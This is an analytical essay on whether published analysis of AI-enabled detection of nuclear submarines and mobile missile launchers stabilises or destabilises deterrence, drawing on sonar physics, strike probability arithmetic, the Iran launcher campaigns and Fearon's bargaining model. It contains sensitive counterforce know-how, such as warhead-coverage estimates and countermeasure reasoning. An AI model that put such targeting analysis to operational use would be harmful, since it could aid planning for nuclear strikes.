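# Does Public Analysis of AI Threats to Nuclear Deterrence Make War Between Rivals More or Less Likely?

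## Hidden weapons, stability and what counts as public analysis

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading another state from attacking by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The threat depends on weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike, and several of the nine protect theirs mainly by hiding them in submarines or on trucks that move around. Analysts now debate publicly whether artificial intelligence will let one state find another's hidden weapons. In *The End of MAD?*, Glaser (2025) describes a new debate over whether machine learning, small satellites, cyber weapons and quantum technologies will let major powers undermine one another's ability to retaliate. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other no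 matter who strikes first.) Rival governments can read that debate, and it may make war between them less likely or more likely.

### How retaliation survives an attack

A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. As long as both rivals have it, a first strike by either would be suicidal, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, put it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Counterforce means attacking, or being able to attack, an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Lalwani described three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy every weapon at once, cut the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the victim launches. States have prepared for the loss of those networks. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens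 after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

A missile submarine, which is nuclear-powered and carries nuclear ballistic missiles, has little protection other than being hidden. In the same interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Lalwani's co-author, explained why hiding has been enough. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater stops radar almost completely, so searchers depend on sound, but the ocean is noisy and distorts sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

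Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry and fire ballistic missiles, survive in a similar way on land. Crews park them under netting or bridges or in tunnels, and drive them in short bursts at night or beneath cloud. An attacker needs to know where every launcher will be when the warheads arrive, so an hour-old position may be useless.

Silos are different because everyone knows where they are. They are protected by their hardness, since only something close to a direct hit will destroy one, and by their number. The United States has 400 missiles in silos with one warhead on each. An attacker who aims two warheads at every silo, to be fairly sure of destroying it, uses 800 warheads to destroy 400. The exchange favors the attacker when each missile in a silo carries many warheads. Russia's 40 oldest heavy missiles can carry up to ten apiece, so 80 attacking warheads could destroy as many as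 400. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that multiple warheads put pressure on silo owners to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing their best weapons.

Launch on warning is the practice of launching missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before the first warhead lands. It leaves little time to decide, because a land-based missile flies between the United States and Russia or China in less than half an hour. Russia and the United States have long kept missiles on high alert for this reason, and China is developing a similar posture. According to an American defence department assessment that Kristensen and Korda cite, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Launch on warning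 makes a country dependent on its sensors, which can be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the night in 1983 when the Soviet warning system showed an American attack that was not happening, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead.

The nine states mix these methods in very different proportions. The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026.

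| State | Missile submarines | Land-based missile launchers | Main nuclear aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 14 | 400, all in silos | 65 |
| Russia | 13 | 324, in silos and mobile | 60 |
| China | 6 | 343 in silos, 432 mobile (about 200 of the mobile ones have no nuclear role) | 20 |
| Britain | 4 | none | none |
| France | 4 | none | 50 |
| India | 3 | 88 | 48 |
| Pakistan | none | 126 | 36 |
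| North Korea | none | number uncertain | none known |
| Israel | none, though 5 diesel-electric submarines may carry nuclear cruise missiles | 50 | 50 |

Britain depends entirely on concealment, with one submarine always on patrol carrying about 40 warheads. France assigns 240 of its 290 warheads to submarines, and the United States keeps about 970 of its 1,770 deployed warheads at sea. A breakthrough in finding submarines would therefore hurt the Western powers most. Russia and China spread their warheads across submarines, trucks and silos, and an attacker would have to destroy all three within the same few minutes.

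### What "stable" can mean

People who write about deterrence often call a weapon or policy stabilising without specifying what it makes more stable. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Without it, a leader may preempt, firing because an enemy attack seems imminent. Arms race stability means that neither side feels pressed to enlarge or alter its forces. Preventive war is a separate risk, because a leader who starts one may expect no attack this year or next but fear facing a stronger rival later.

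Crisis stability can hold or improve while arms race stability worsens or the risk of preventive war rises. China's new silo fields make a disarming attack on China harder, which should reduce the temptation to try one in a crisis, though launch on warning may offset some of that gain. But SIPRI (2026) reports that advocates of a larger American arsenal now justify it as a response to the Chinese deployments, so arms race stability has suffered. If a state's submarines and launchers are safe today, but its rival has begun building satellites that might expose them in ten years, crisis stability is intact because neither side can disarm the other yet. The risk of preventive war has still gone up. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists attacks on a rival's data centres among the options of a state that is falling behind in AI. Such attacks would probably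 start a war, and they work only if they come early.

A published article could plausibly do the same, calming a crisis while speeding up an arms race.

### What counts as public analysis

Public analysis is openly published assessment by people who do not speak for a government. "Openly published" means that a rival's officials can read it, and that everyone knows they can. "Assessment" means a judgement about what a capability can do, or what would follow from it, with reasons that a reader can examine. A satellite photograph becomes analysis when someone argues from it. An author who takes public money or holds a state job still counts as not speaking for a government, provided that no government has issued the text as its own position.

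Official disclosure, a government's deliberate release of information about its own capabilities or plans, is becoming rarer. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing the size of its stockpile and the number of its deployed warheads and missiles. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its stockpile and no longer disclose the total. New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Kristensen and Korda now have to estimate the deployed forces that the two governments used to declare.

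A leak makes a government's information public against its will. Documents leaked in December 2025, for instance, indicated that Russia was producing a longer-range version of its Iskander missile. Espionage gives information to one government, which usually takes care that the other side does not find out. In diplomatic exchanges, experts from rival countries test ideas on each other, often in private. These exchanges, or something close to them, sometimes produce a public text, but they need not. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes an appeal against the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations that Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued from Rome in July 2026. What such people say to one another in private is known only to them and perhaps to their governments.

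Private communication and public analysis inform each other. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may keep up to 34 warheads on deployed missiles, based partly on what American officials told them privately. A Chinese reader could reasonably ask how much the published estimate reflects Washington's own view.

Think tanks paid by a defence ministry are a borderline case. RAND in the United States, for example, does much of its research under government contracts. A think tank's open reports count as public analysis when its researchers reach their own conclusions and the ministry does not adopt them. This holds even if the reports go through a security review before publication, since a reviewer who removes secrets has not endorsed the rest. If the ministry dictates the conclusion and uses the think tank to send a message, the report is official disclosure. A study that goes only to the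 ministry is not public.

A journal article by a state-employed scientist is harder to classify. In August 2025 a team led by Meng Hao, a senior engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, published a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Electronics Optics & Control* on an AI system for hunting submarines. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, in the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the team calculated that only one submarine in twenty would escape. The definition depends on who is speaking, so the paper counts as public analysis, because engineers signed it and it doesn't commit Beijing to anything. But a foreign intelligence officer will reasonably suspect that someone in authority allowed it to appear, and may treat that permission as a message even if nobody intended one.

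Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the American defence and intelligence communities. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might devise ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, and he urged nuclear-armed democracies to make their deterrents more secure. The essay passes the authority test for public analysis because Amodei does not speak for Washington. It only just passes the assessment test, because it raises the possibility without describing any method of detection. The remark carries weight because the head of a leading laboratory knows things about unreleased systems that outsiders do not, and a reader in Moscow or Beijing cannot tell whether he is drawing on that knowledge. A footnote adds that differing assessments of the deterrent might themselves be destabilising.

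### How much disarmament is enough

How alarming this is depends on an old dispute. One school holds that only a near-certain ability to disarm the enemy matters, because even a few surviving warheads would be catastrophic for the attacker. The other values damage limitation, destroying enough of an enemy's nuclear forces to substantially reduce the harm they can do.

A small calculation shows where they part. China's six missile submarines carry 12 missiles each, with about one warhead per missile, or 72 in all. Suppose that all six are at sea and that an attacker can find and sink each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. There is thus a 47 per cent chance that at least one survives with a dozen warheads, and this leaves out every truck and silo. Yet the average number of surviving warheads falls from 72 to about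 7. Anyone who demands near-certainty looks at the 47 per cent and stops there, while a believer in damage limitation looks at the drop from 72 to 7. (Independence is a generous simplification. A trick that fools the sensors once might fool them six times, and then all 72 warheads survive.)

Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, argued that the United States should not try to preserve a damage-limitation capability against China. They thought it technically infeasible, of no added value as a deterrent, and likely to heighten tension and the risk of nuclear escalation in a crisis. According to the Belfer Center's *Forgoing U.S. Damage-Limitation against China's Nuclear Weapons*, a policy brief based on their article, space-based radar and missile defence are unlikely to be enough to make damage limitation feasible if China adopts suitable countermeasures and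 operates its forces well. Green and Long replied in 2017 that damage limitation in a long arms race is far more technically plausible than Glaser and Fetter had argued, and that it can make a vital contribution to American strategy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy explained the case for it by saying that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that an enemy who believes you can limit the damage will take your threats more seriously.

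How much the technical forecasts matter depends on which school is right. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, finds that AI can improve the processing of passive sonar (listening for a submarine without sending out a pulse), but only gradually. This finding is almost irrelevant if only near-certainty matters, but if damage limitation matters, every improvement has some value to the searcher and gives the other side something to worry about.

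Most academics, by Winter-Levy's account, belong to the near-certainty school, while the American government has long belonged to the other. For this question, the government's view matters more than which school is right, because a Chinese planner who reads about a partial American advantage has to take that view into account. Glaser and Fetter's objections support the same conclusion, since an advantage that is useless to its owner can still frighten a rival.

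### Two answers

One argument is that open analysis makes war less likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that new technologies go through periods of hype, when people overestimate their effectiveness, and that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. A government that wrongly believes its submarines are about to become visible may therefore act rashly. A careful published study can correct the error, and both sides can check its reasoning without having to trust each other. If the threat is real, early warning gives the defender time for netting, decoys and quieter submarines. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI starts from the premise that states will take high-risk steps to preserve a failing deterrent, and concludes that understanding AI's effect on deterrence is crucial. Because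 governments are publishing less about their arsenals, outsiders will have to provide much of that understanding.

The same premise can also support the conclusion that public analysis makes war more likely. If states take high-risk steps when they fear for their deterrent, a persuasive article may be enough to prompt them. Pimpale argues that believing they will become vulnerable would give major powers reason to expand their arsenals, rely on launch on warning and target each other's AI and chip industries, even before anyone had finished building the systems they feared. Accurate analysis doesn't remove this risk, because a state that correctly expects to be weak in ten years has a reason to act while it is still strong. Publishing a method for finding launchers also helps anyone who wants to find them. Reassuring papers might offset some of this, but the Chinese or Russian government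 has no obvious reason to believe an American author who writes that its submarines are safe.

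## What AI can do to find submarines and mobile missiles

A published warning about hidden weapons can correct a mistake or spread one, depending on whether it accurately describes what AI can do to find them. Only a few governments know how good the best classified sensors are, so outsiders have to rely on physics, cost estimates, computer models and, since 2025, the record of a real hunt for missile trucks in Iran. On that evidence, missile submarines that are quiet today will probably stay hidden for about another twenty years. Mobile launchers are easier to find, though the clearest successes so far seem to have depended more on drones and spies than on AI.

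### Where AI enters a submarine hunt

To destroy a missile submarine, a navy has to detect something, decide that it is a submarine, work out where it is, follow it and bring a weapon within range. Stefanick (2025) argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the side being hunted can add uncertainty at every stage by using jamming and decoys as well as staying quiet.

Navies find submarines mainly with passive sonar. The crew of a quiet attack submarine can listen for a noisier one, take the direction of the sound and manoeuvre until they can work out its position. AI helps process the sound, and a trained algorithm may pick out faint machinery noise that a human operator would miss. But setting any detector to miss fewer submarines also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose a navy divides its search area into 100,000 squares, ten of which contain a submarine. Its algorithm detects nine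 of the ten submarines but also flags one in every hundred empty squares, so the navy gets nine real contacts and about 1,000 false ones. If better AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the navy would still have about 100 false contacts to check while the submarines kept moving.

Stefanick writes that passive detection ranges, the distances at which sonar can pick up a submarine's own sounds, appear to be shrinking for all submarines despite better sonar, because signal processing cannot in general make up for quieter machinery and a noisier sea. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that climate change is also reducing the distance at which sonar works in most of the areas studied. Navies have turned increasingly to active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but the pulse also reveals the searcher, and submarine builders use coatings that absorb it.

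Optimists about detection put most of their hope in data fusion, which combines many kinds of sensor so that weak clues add up. If a second sensor of a quite different kind covered the same 100,000 squares equally well and made mistakes independently of the first, a navy could count only the contacts that both detected. It would then have about eight real contacts and only ten false ones. The logic is sound, but it requires that second sensor, and the candidates are weak.

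Magnetic detectors sense how a submarine's steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field. The disturbance fades with roughly the cube of the distance, so a detector a thousand times more sensitive reaches only ten times as far. Satellite radar might still detect the slight wake that a submerged submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale also proposes satellites carrying lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light. He thinks lidar could reveal even a stationary submarine if the weather is clear and the submarine is shallow enough. He accepts that satellites would give only momentary positions and that underwater drones would have to follow the submarines.

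In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said that making even part of the ocean transparent would take an enormous number of drones, and that most drones can't operate for long and can communicate secretly only over short distances. A network that covered everything would also have to extend into waters where the other side could sabotage it.

### What the forecasters disagree about

Sanchez has made the most direct attempt to determine which of these technologies matter. In an MIT talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he described making order-of-magnitude estimates of what each of the technologies raised most often in the debate could add. Such estimates can rule out a sensor that falls short by a factor of a thousand, but not one that falls short by a factor of three.

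He examined five technologies. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors fail because they do not address what currently limits detection. Space-based sensors and lidar would need advances far beyond what looks plausible in the foreseeable future. He expects only gradual progress in applying AI to passive sonar, based on the algorithms in the unclassified literature. In the 2026 article he concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

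The negative findings about sensors are probably the most reliable, because secrecy does not change how light and radio waves behave in seawater. The judgement about AI is less certain, because navies don't publish their best sonar processing or the recordings they would train it on, and their secret systems could be well ahead of public ones. Sanchez and Pimpale also contradict each other on satellites, and Sanchez has the better case. Pimpale relies on research showing that radar can detect wakes "in certain conditions", but an attacker attempting a disarming strike could not wait for those conditions to occur over every submarine at once.

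Stefanick reaches a similar conclusion from the behaviour of the two sides. He argues that better sensors, drones and processing will reach the United States, Russia and China at roughly the same time, and that all of them are easier to install and maintain close to home. China can install sensors in the South China Sea to protect its own submarines far more easily than the American navy can install them there to find those submarines. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next twenty years and beyond.

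How safe missile submarines are today varies a good deal by country. American ones roam the open ocean and need no escort. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect, so they stay in "bastions", waters near home that aircraft, surface ships and attack submarines defend. Their most dangerous opponent is the American attack submarine, whose numbers fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 by 2022. But *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the present Chinese class as two orders of magnitude noisier than its American and Russian counterparts, and probably not survivable. For parts of the Cold War, the American navy was good at tracking noisy Soviet submarines without AI.

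By contrast, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University concluded in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that science and technology were at least likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to make the oceans transparent by the 2050s. They used Intelfuze, a program that intelligence analysts use to turn poor, uncertain and conflicting evidence into probabilities, and rated broad areas of future science rather than particular devices. Even a generous allowance for progress in hiding lowered the probability of detection only from "very likely" to "likely".

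Part of the disagreement is about dates, since Stefanick's twenty years end in 2045, and he and the Australians could both be right. The conflict with Sanchez is more real and comes from a difference in method. Rating broad fields of science allows for inventions nobody has thought of yet, which a survey of known sensors can't do, but it gives a sceptical reader no mechanism to check. The physical estimates deserve more weight for the next two decades, but a government ordering submarines that will enter service in the 2030s and sail for decades afterwards has good reason to worry about the Australian answer too. Even then, "transparent" in the Australian sense means that a navy can detect submarines, not that it can track them all and sink them at once.

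Some engineers expect the oceans to become transparent much sooner. Stupples, a professor at City St George's, University of London, writes that submarines will no longer move unseen, and Asia Times reports that he expects this in the mid-2030s. In the same article, two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute note that the Chinese claim of 5 per cent submarine survival depends on many layers of connected sensors.

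### Destroying every submarine at once

Finding one submarine is not enough to disarm a rival. Winter-Levy said that a single missile submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so one that escapes is probably enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory. If a rival has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker can destroy each with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.995 for each submarine, reducing the failure rate from one in twenty to about one in two hundred.

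Multiplying the probabilities assumes that failures against different submarines are independent. A real attacker would use the same sensors and the same algorithm against all ten, so errors would tend to occur together. In the extreme case, the method either works against all ten, with probability 0.95, or fails against all ten because the defender has changed something the algorithm depends on. The attacker's chance against any given submarine is still 0.95, but the chance of destroying all ten rises from 60 to 95 per cent, and the chance of destroying none rises from about one in ten trillion to 5 per cent.

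This makes it very hard for the attacker to know its odds of success. Its crews can practise following individual submarines in peacetime and count how often they lose one, but they can't learn from this about a decoy or tactic that the other navy is saving for war. If there is a one in ten chance that such a surprise defeats the whole method, the probability of complete success cannot exceed 90 per cent, however good the sensors become.

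Large fleets benefit most from this arithmetic. Britain keeps one missile submarine on patrol, and according to CSIS, China does too. For an attacker facing either country, the chance of destroying every missile submarine at sea is the chance of destroying one. The country's other missile submarines are in port, where Stefanick assumes satellites can see them.

### Launchers on land

AI has more data to work with on land than at sea. Winter-Levy called the search for mobile launchers in many ways a proven application of AI. The United States probably collects more satellite pictures, aircraft data and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and China's parades of launchers through Beijing provide pictures for training an algorithm. AI mainly helps by speeding up the search and narrowing the area to be searched.

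Speed matters because the area in which a truck might be grows with the square of the time since someone last saw it. At 40 km/h, a launcher can travel 6.7 km in ten minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. After thirty minutes it can have gone 20 km, and the circle covers about 1,260 square kilometres. These are upper limits, since trucks mostly keep to roads. The area keeps growing until the warhead lands. Software that recognises a launcher in seconds instead of an hour therefore helps the attacker greatly, but it doesn't make up for the launcher's movement during the missile's flight unless the attacker can redirect the missile on the way.

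In most unclassified models, the attacker deals with the remaining uncertainty by covering the whole area with nuclear warheads, so nine times the area takes nine times the warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 230 mobile launchers with a nuclear role as of January 2026. If each ten-minute circle took three warheads (a number chosen only for illustration), the attack would use about 700, while thirty-minute circles would require more than 6,000. The United States has 1,770 deployed. A moderate gain in speed could therefore turn an impossible attack into one that a planner might at least draft. But even with a 0.995 chance of destroying each launcher, the attacker would have only a 32 per cent chance of destroying all 230, again assuming independence.

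Satellites have become much cheaper, which is one reason for the new worry. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare the French SPOT satellites of 1986 to 1993 with the SkySats that the American company Planet now operates. A SPOT satellite weighed 1,800 kg, cost $200 million to build and showed details as small as 10 metres. A SkySat weighs 110 kg, costs under $5 million and shows details as small as half a metre. Planet's 21 SkySats photograph a given place about six times a day, and the company plans to raise that to 30. Even 30 visits a day would leave 48 minutes between pictures, long enough for a launcher to travel 32 km, and these cameras need daylight and clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran add that cheap satellites also help the country hiding its weapons, because a large constellation for attack warning and communications is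 harder to destroy than a few big satellites.

Radar works at night and through cloud. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald examined what it would take to track mobile launchers from space with radar alone. He designed several satellite constellations, simulated how often each would detect launchers, and modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about their locations grows. He then modelled attacks on a peer and on a weaker opponent, with warheads covering the areas where launchers might be. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, at a total cost on the order of a few hundred billion dollars. He also tested countermeasures, and several that were cheap or already available worked well enough for him to conclude that radar satellites were unlikely to upset strategic stability.

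In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani drew examples of countermeasures from a later paper by MacDonald. Defenders can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers that look and behave like real ones, or destroy satellites in a crisis to open gaps in coverage. These measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

Bracken (2020) took a more alarming view in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, published a year before the thesis. He also thought that no single sensor would deliver the breakthrough, but he expected it to come from combining drone video, satellites, hacked computers, phone tracking, security cameras and informers, all making frequent and stealthy contact with the same target. AI would aim the sensors and combine what they collect. He thought progress would be rapid because the underlying technology came from commercial companies, and he warned that a plausible first-strike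 threat was returning "in a way not seen since the 1980s". MacDonald modelled only one kind of sensor, so his results do not refute Bracken. The wars in Iran came closer to testing the full combination.

### The hunt for Iran's launchers

Iran's launchers carry conventional missiles, but an air force would look for nuclear ones in much the same way. Israel attacked them in the twelve-day war of June 2025, after years of preparation in which its agents penetrated the Iranian military and smuggled in attack drones. CSIS reports Israel's claim that it destroyed 120 launchers, a third of the force. *Ballistic Missile Launchers* (Atashjameh, 2025) cites Prime Minister Netanyahu's figure of more than half and a later military estimate of two thirds. *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, attributes the success to Iran's weak air defences. Israeli aircraft could hit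 the launchers as they came out of their underground bases, then hit the tunnel entrances and trap the remaining missiles inside.

The United States and Israel hunted Iran's mobile launchers again, on a much larger scale, between 28 February and 8 April 2026. Fabian Hoffmann of the Oslo Nuclear Project, writing for CEPA early in that war, called the 2025 campaign arguably the first in which aircraft had destroyed mobile launchers in large numbers. He presumed that drones were watching the bunkers, flying over Iran almost unopposed, and thought that pre-war intelligence on bases and routes also helped. AI may well have been used to sort the pictures, but Hoffmann did not mention it and his explanation does not depend on it.

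*US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues at CNN, reports that American intelligence judged about half of Iran's launchers to be intact after five weeks of bombing. Israeli officials put the operational share at 20 to 25 per cent. The estimates differ largely because Israel left out launchers buried in caves and tunnels, while the American figure may have included them. The Pentagon called the CNN report "completely wrong". In May, *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), from FDD, a Washington institute that argues for further strikes, also put launcher losses at about half.

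Missiles were no easier to count. In late March, Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed*, that another third had probably been damaged or buried out of reach. By November, the United States estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of its pre-war stock, Ben Ari (2026) reported on the Israeli news site ynet. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, officials found the exact number difficult to track. Two of the world's best intelligence services, with aircraft overhead for weeks, couldn't agree on how many launchers they had destroyed.

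The campaign was still a success by the standards of conventional war. The Pentagon said that Iranian missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent by mid-March, and a launcher trapped in a tunnel cannot fire until it is dug out. A strike meant to disarm a nuclear power has to meet a stricter standard. Hoffmann estimated that Iran launched 600 to 700 ballistic missiles in the first six days, and a handful of nuclear warheads among them would have been a catastrophe for the attackers. Atashjameh notes that Iran can rebuild launchers from ordinary commercial trucks, but this matters less in a nuclear first strike, which would be over long before any factory delivered a replacement.

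The Iranian evidence applies only partly to Russia or China. It shows that patient espionage and constant surveillance can defeat mobile launchers far more often than the failed hunt for Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had led people to think. Russia is also vulnerable to that sort of preparation. In 2025, after 18 months of preparation, Ukraine used drones hidden in cargo trucks to hit strategic bombers at their airfields. But drones could circle over Iran because its air defences had collapsed, and CSIS points out that nobody can count on air superiority over China. China is also about six times the size of Iran, and Russia about ten times.

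For China, CSIS offers a model instead, based on a 2020 study by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang. In that model, an American nuclear strike in the 2030s on a Chinese force already on high alert could leave at most 22 mobile launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Far fewer would survive a strike in peacetime, because the launchers sit in garrisons whose positions are known. That weakness doesn't depend on AI, and China could reduce it by keeping more launchers outside them. But Bracken warns that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so in a crisis could provoke the attack that dispersal is meant to protect against. CSIS thinks it would be dangerous for Washington to try to exploit its advantage, partly because a strike on China would use up warheads needed to deter Russia.

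### If one side gets far ahead in AI

Pimpale is pessimistic more because of costs than because of sensors. He thinks a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a country can always overcome the defense by building more missiles. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the leading country's engineering and paperwork and cut its costs tenfold or more. An interceptor that cost $100,000 would reverse that advantage, and the same savings would pay for satellites and underwater drones.

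Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold cost cut look difficult. He uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on building and launching things. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale thinks they can, since much of production is white-collar work too. For example, a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 when its parts may be worth a few thousand. But his assumptions about AI may be too cautious. He expected systems to complete multi-day tasks in the early 2030s, and the strongest models of late 2026 already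 often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

An attacker doesn't have to find every submarine and mobile missile if it can shoot down whatever the survivors fire. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says the present American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If one Chinese submarine survived and fired 12 missiles with one warhead apiece, firing all 44 would give at best about a 49 per cent chance of stopping every warhead. If each missile also released one convincing decoy, that chance would fall to 7 per cent at most. Pimpale's remedy is thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. Winter-Levy replies that decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors, and that missiles can also come from unexpected directions or weapons can arrive by another route, such as an underwater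 drone released near a port.

Pimpale also changes the scenario in the attacker's favor. He thinks an attack is most feasible as a surprise in peacetime, when launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. The attacker then has a much better chance of finding them all, but still has to find those few submarines, which Sanchez and Stefanick consider the task least likely to get easier.

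Cheaper satellites might cut the cost of MacDonald's constellation to a tenth, but his finding about countermeasures would still hold, because netting and dummy launchers would confuse the cheaper satellites too. Pimpale expects the leading country to overcome such tricks because its AI can devise responses faster than the defender can adapt. He estimates that this would take two to five years after the country gains a sufficient lead. His expectation is plausible for countermeasures the attacker can observe, but much less so for any the defender keeps hidden until the war starts.

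AI can also help states hide their weapons. Navies can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, as Winter-Levy noted, and a state that knows its missile tests are being watched can alter them to corrupt the data a rival uses to train its algorithms. Edward Geist of RAND focuses on this kind of deception in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that AI may thicken the fog of war instead of lifting it. An attacker's algorithm could then produce high-confidence errors about many targets at once.

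The attacker also cannot find out in advance whether such a strike would work. Militaries can test individual sonars and missiles, but they cannot rehearse destroying every Chinese submarine and launcher within the same few minutes. Simulations are only as good as the attacker's knowledge of forces that the defender works hard to conceal. Lalwani asked whether an American president would simply accept a claim that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

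A government that wants to coerce its rival rather than attack it may not need a test. Pimpale describes a leading state that builds its satellites and interceptors openly, so that its rival concludes it would lose and gives way. The rival cannot run the test either, so it would have to judge the danger from its own intelligence and from what outside experts had published.

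## Private information: when disclosure prevents war and when it causes it

A government that cannot test whether its hidden weapons would survive an attack has to estimate the odds, and so does its rival. When the two estimates conflict, the governments may go to war over a dispute they could have settled. Complete disclosure of each side's strength would remove that danger. Public analysis reveals less, and whether it helps depends largely on how cautious its readers already were.

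### Why war needs explaining

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because war is costly, two states that fight over territory would both have done better to agree on the eventual division without fighting. To explain a war, one therefore has to explain why the two sides couldn't find a bargain, as well as why a state expected to gain from fighting.

In his model, states A and B dispute something worth 1, of which A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war inflicts losses of a on A and b on B. Fighting is worth p − a to A on average, so A prefers any larger share to war. Fighting is worth 1 − p − b to B on average, so B also prefers any larger share to war, which means any x below p + b. Both states therefore prefer every x between p − a and p + b to war. This bargaining range has width a + b, so it exists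 whenever war inflicts any losses, and it widens as war becomes more destructive.

Fearon illustrates this with two people who can either split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. The fight is worth $30 to each, so both would rather accept any split that gives each at least $31. The argument assumes that states can divide whatever they are disputing and that their leaders don't enjoy gambling. He thinks both usually hold.

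Mutual optimism can make the range disappear. If both people are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. More generally, suppose A puts its chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r. If p + r − 1 exceeds the combined costs of war, no bargain is acceptable to both.

Rational governments with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so Fearon traces such disagreements to private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. The two sides could in principle share what they know, but a weak state gains by exaggerating its strength, and a strong one may want to hide its strength so that it can surprise its rival. Statements alone therefore do little to persuade a rival. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate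 military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected "blustering" from St Petersburg and took little notice.

The 1904 war between Japan and Russia is Fearon's example of a disagreement about strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew a good deal about Russian forces in the region from its intelligence service, and few foreigners understood how much its own army had improved. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia made no real concessions because it thought itself much stronger. Japan could not simply announce that it was better prepared than the Russians believed. The Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

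### A noisy study can start a war

Suppose that state A hides its missiles and state B doesn't know how well. If A hides them well, it is strong and would win a war with probability 0.7. If it hides them badly, it is weak and would win with probability 0.4. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A knows whether it is strong or weak. B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or fights.

A strong A expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and a weak A expects 0.3. If B offers 0.6, A accepts whether it is strong or weak, and B keeps 0.4. B can also gamble by offering 0.3, which a weak A accepts, leaving B with 0.7. A strong A fights, and B gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If B thinks that A is strong with probability q, the gamble gives B an expected 0.7(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.7 − 0.5q, which is more than 0.4 whenever q is below 0.6. At q = 0.5, B gambles, and the risk of war is 50 per cent even though neither side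 has made a mistake.

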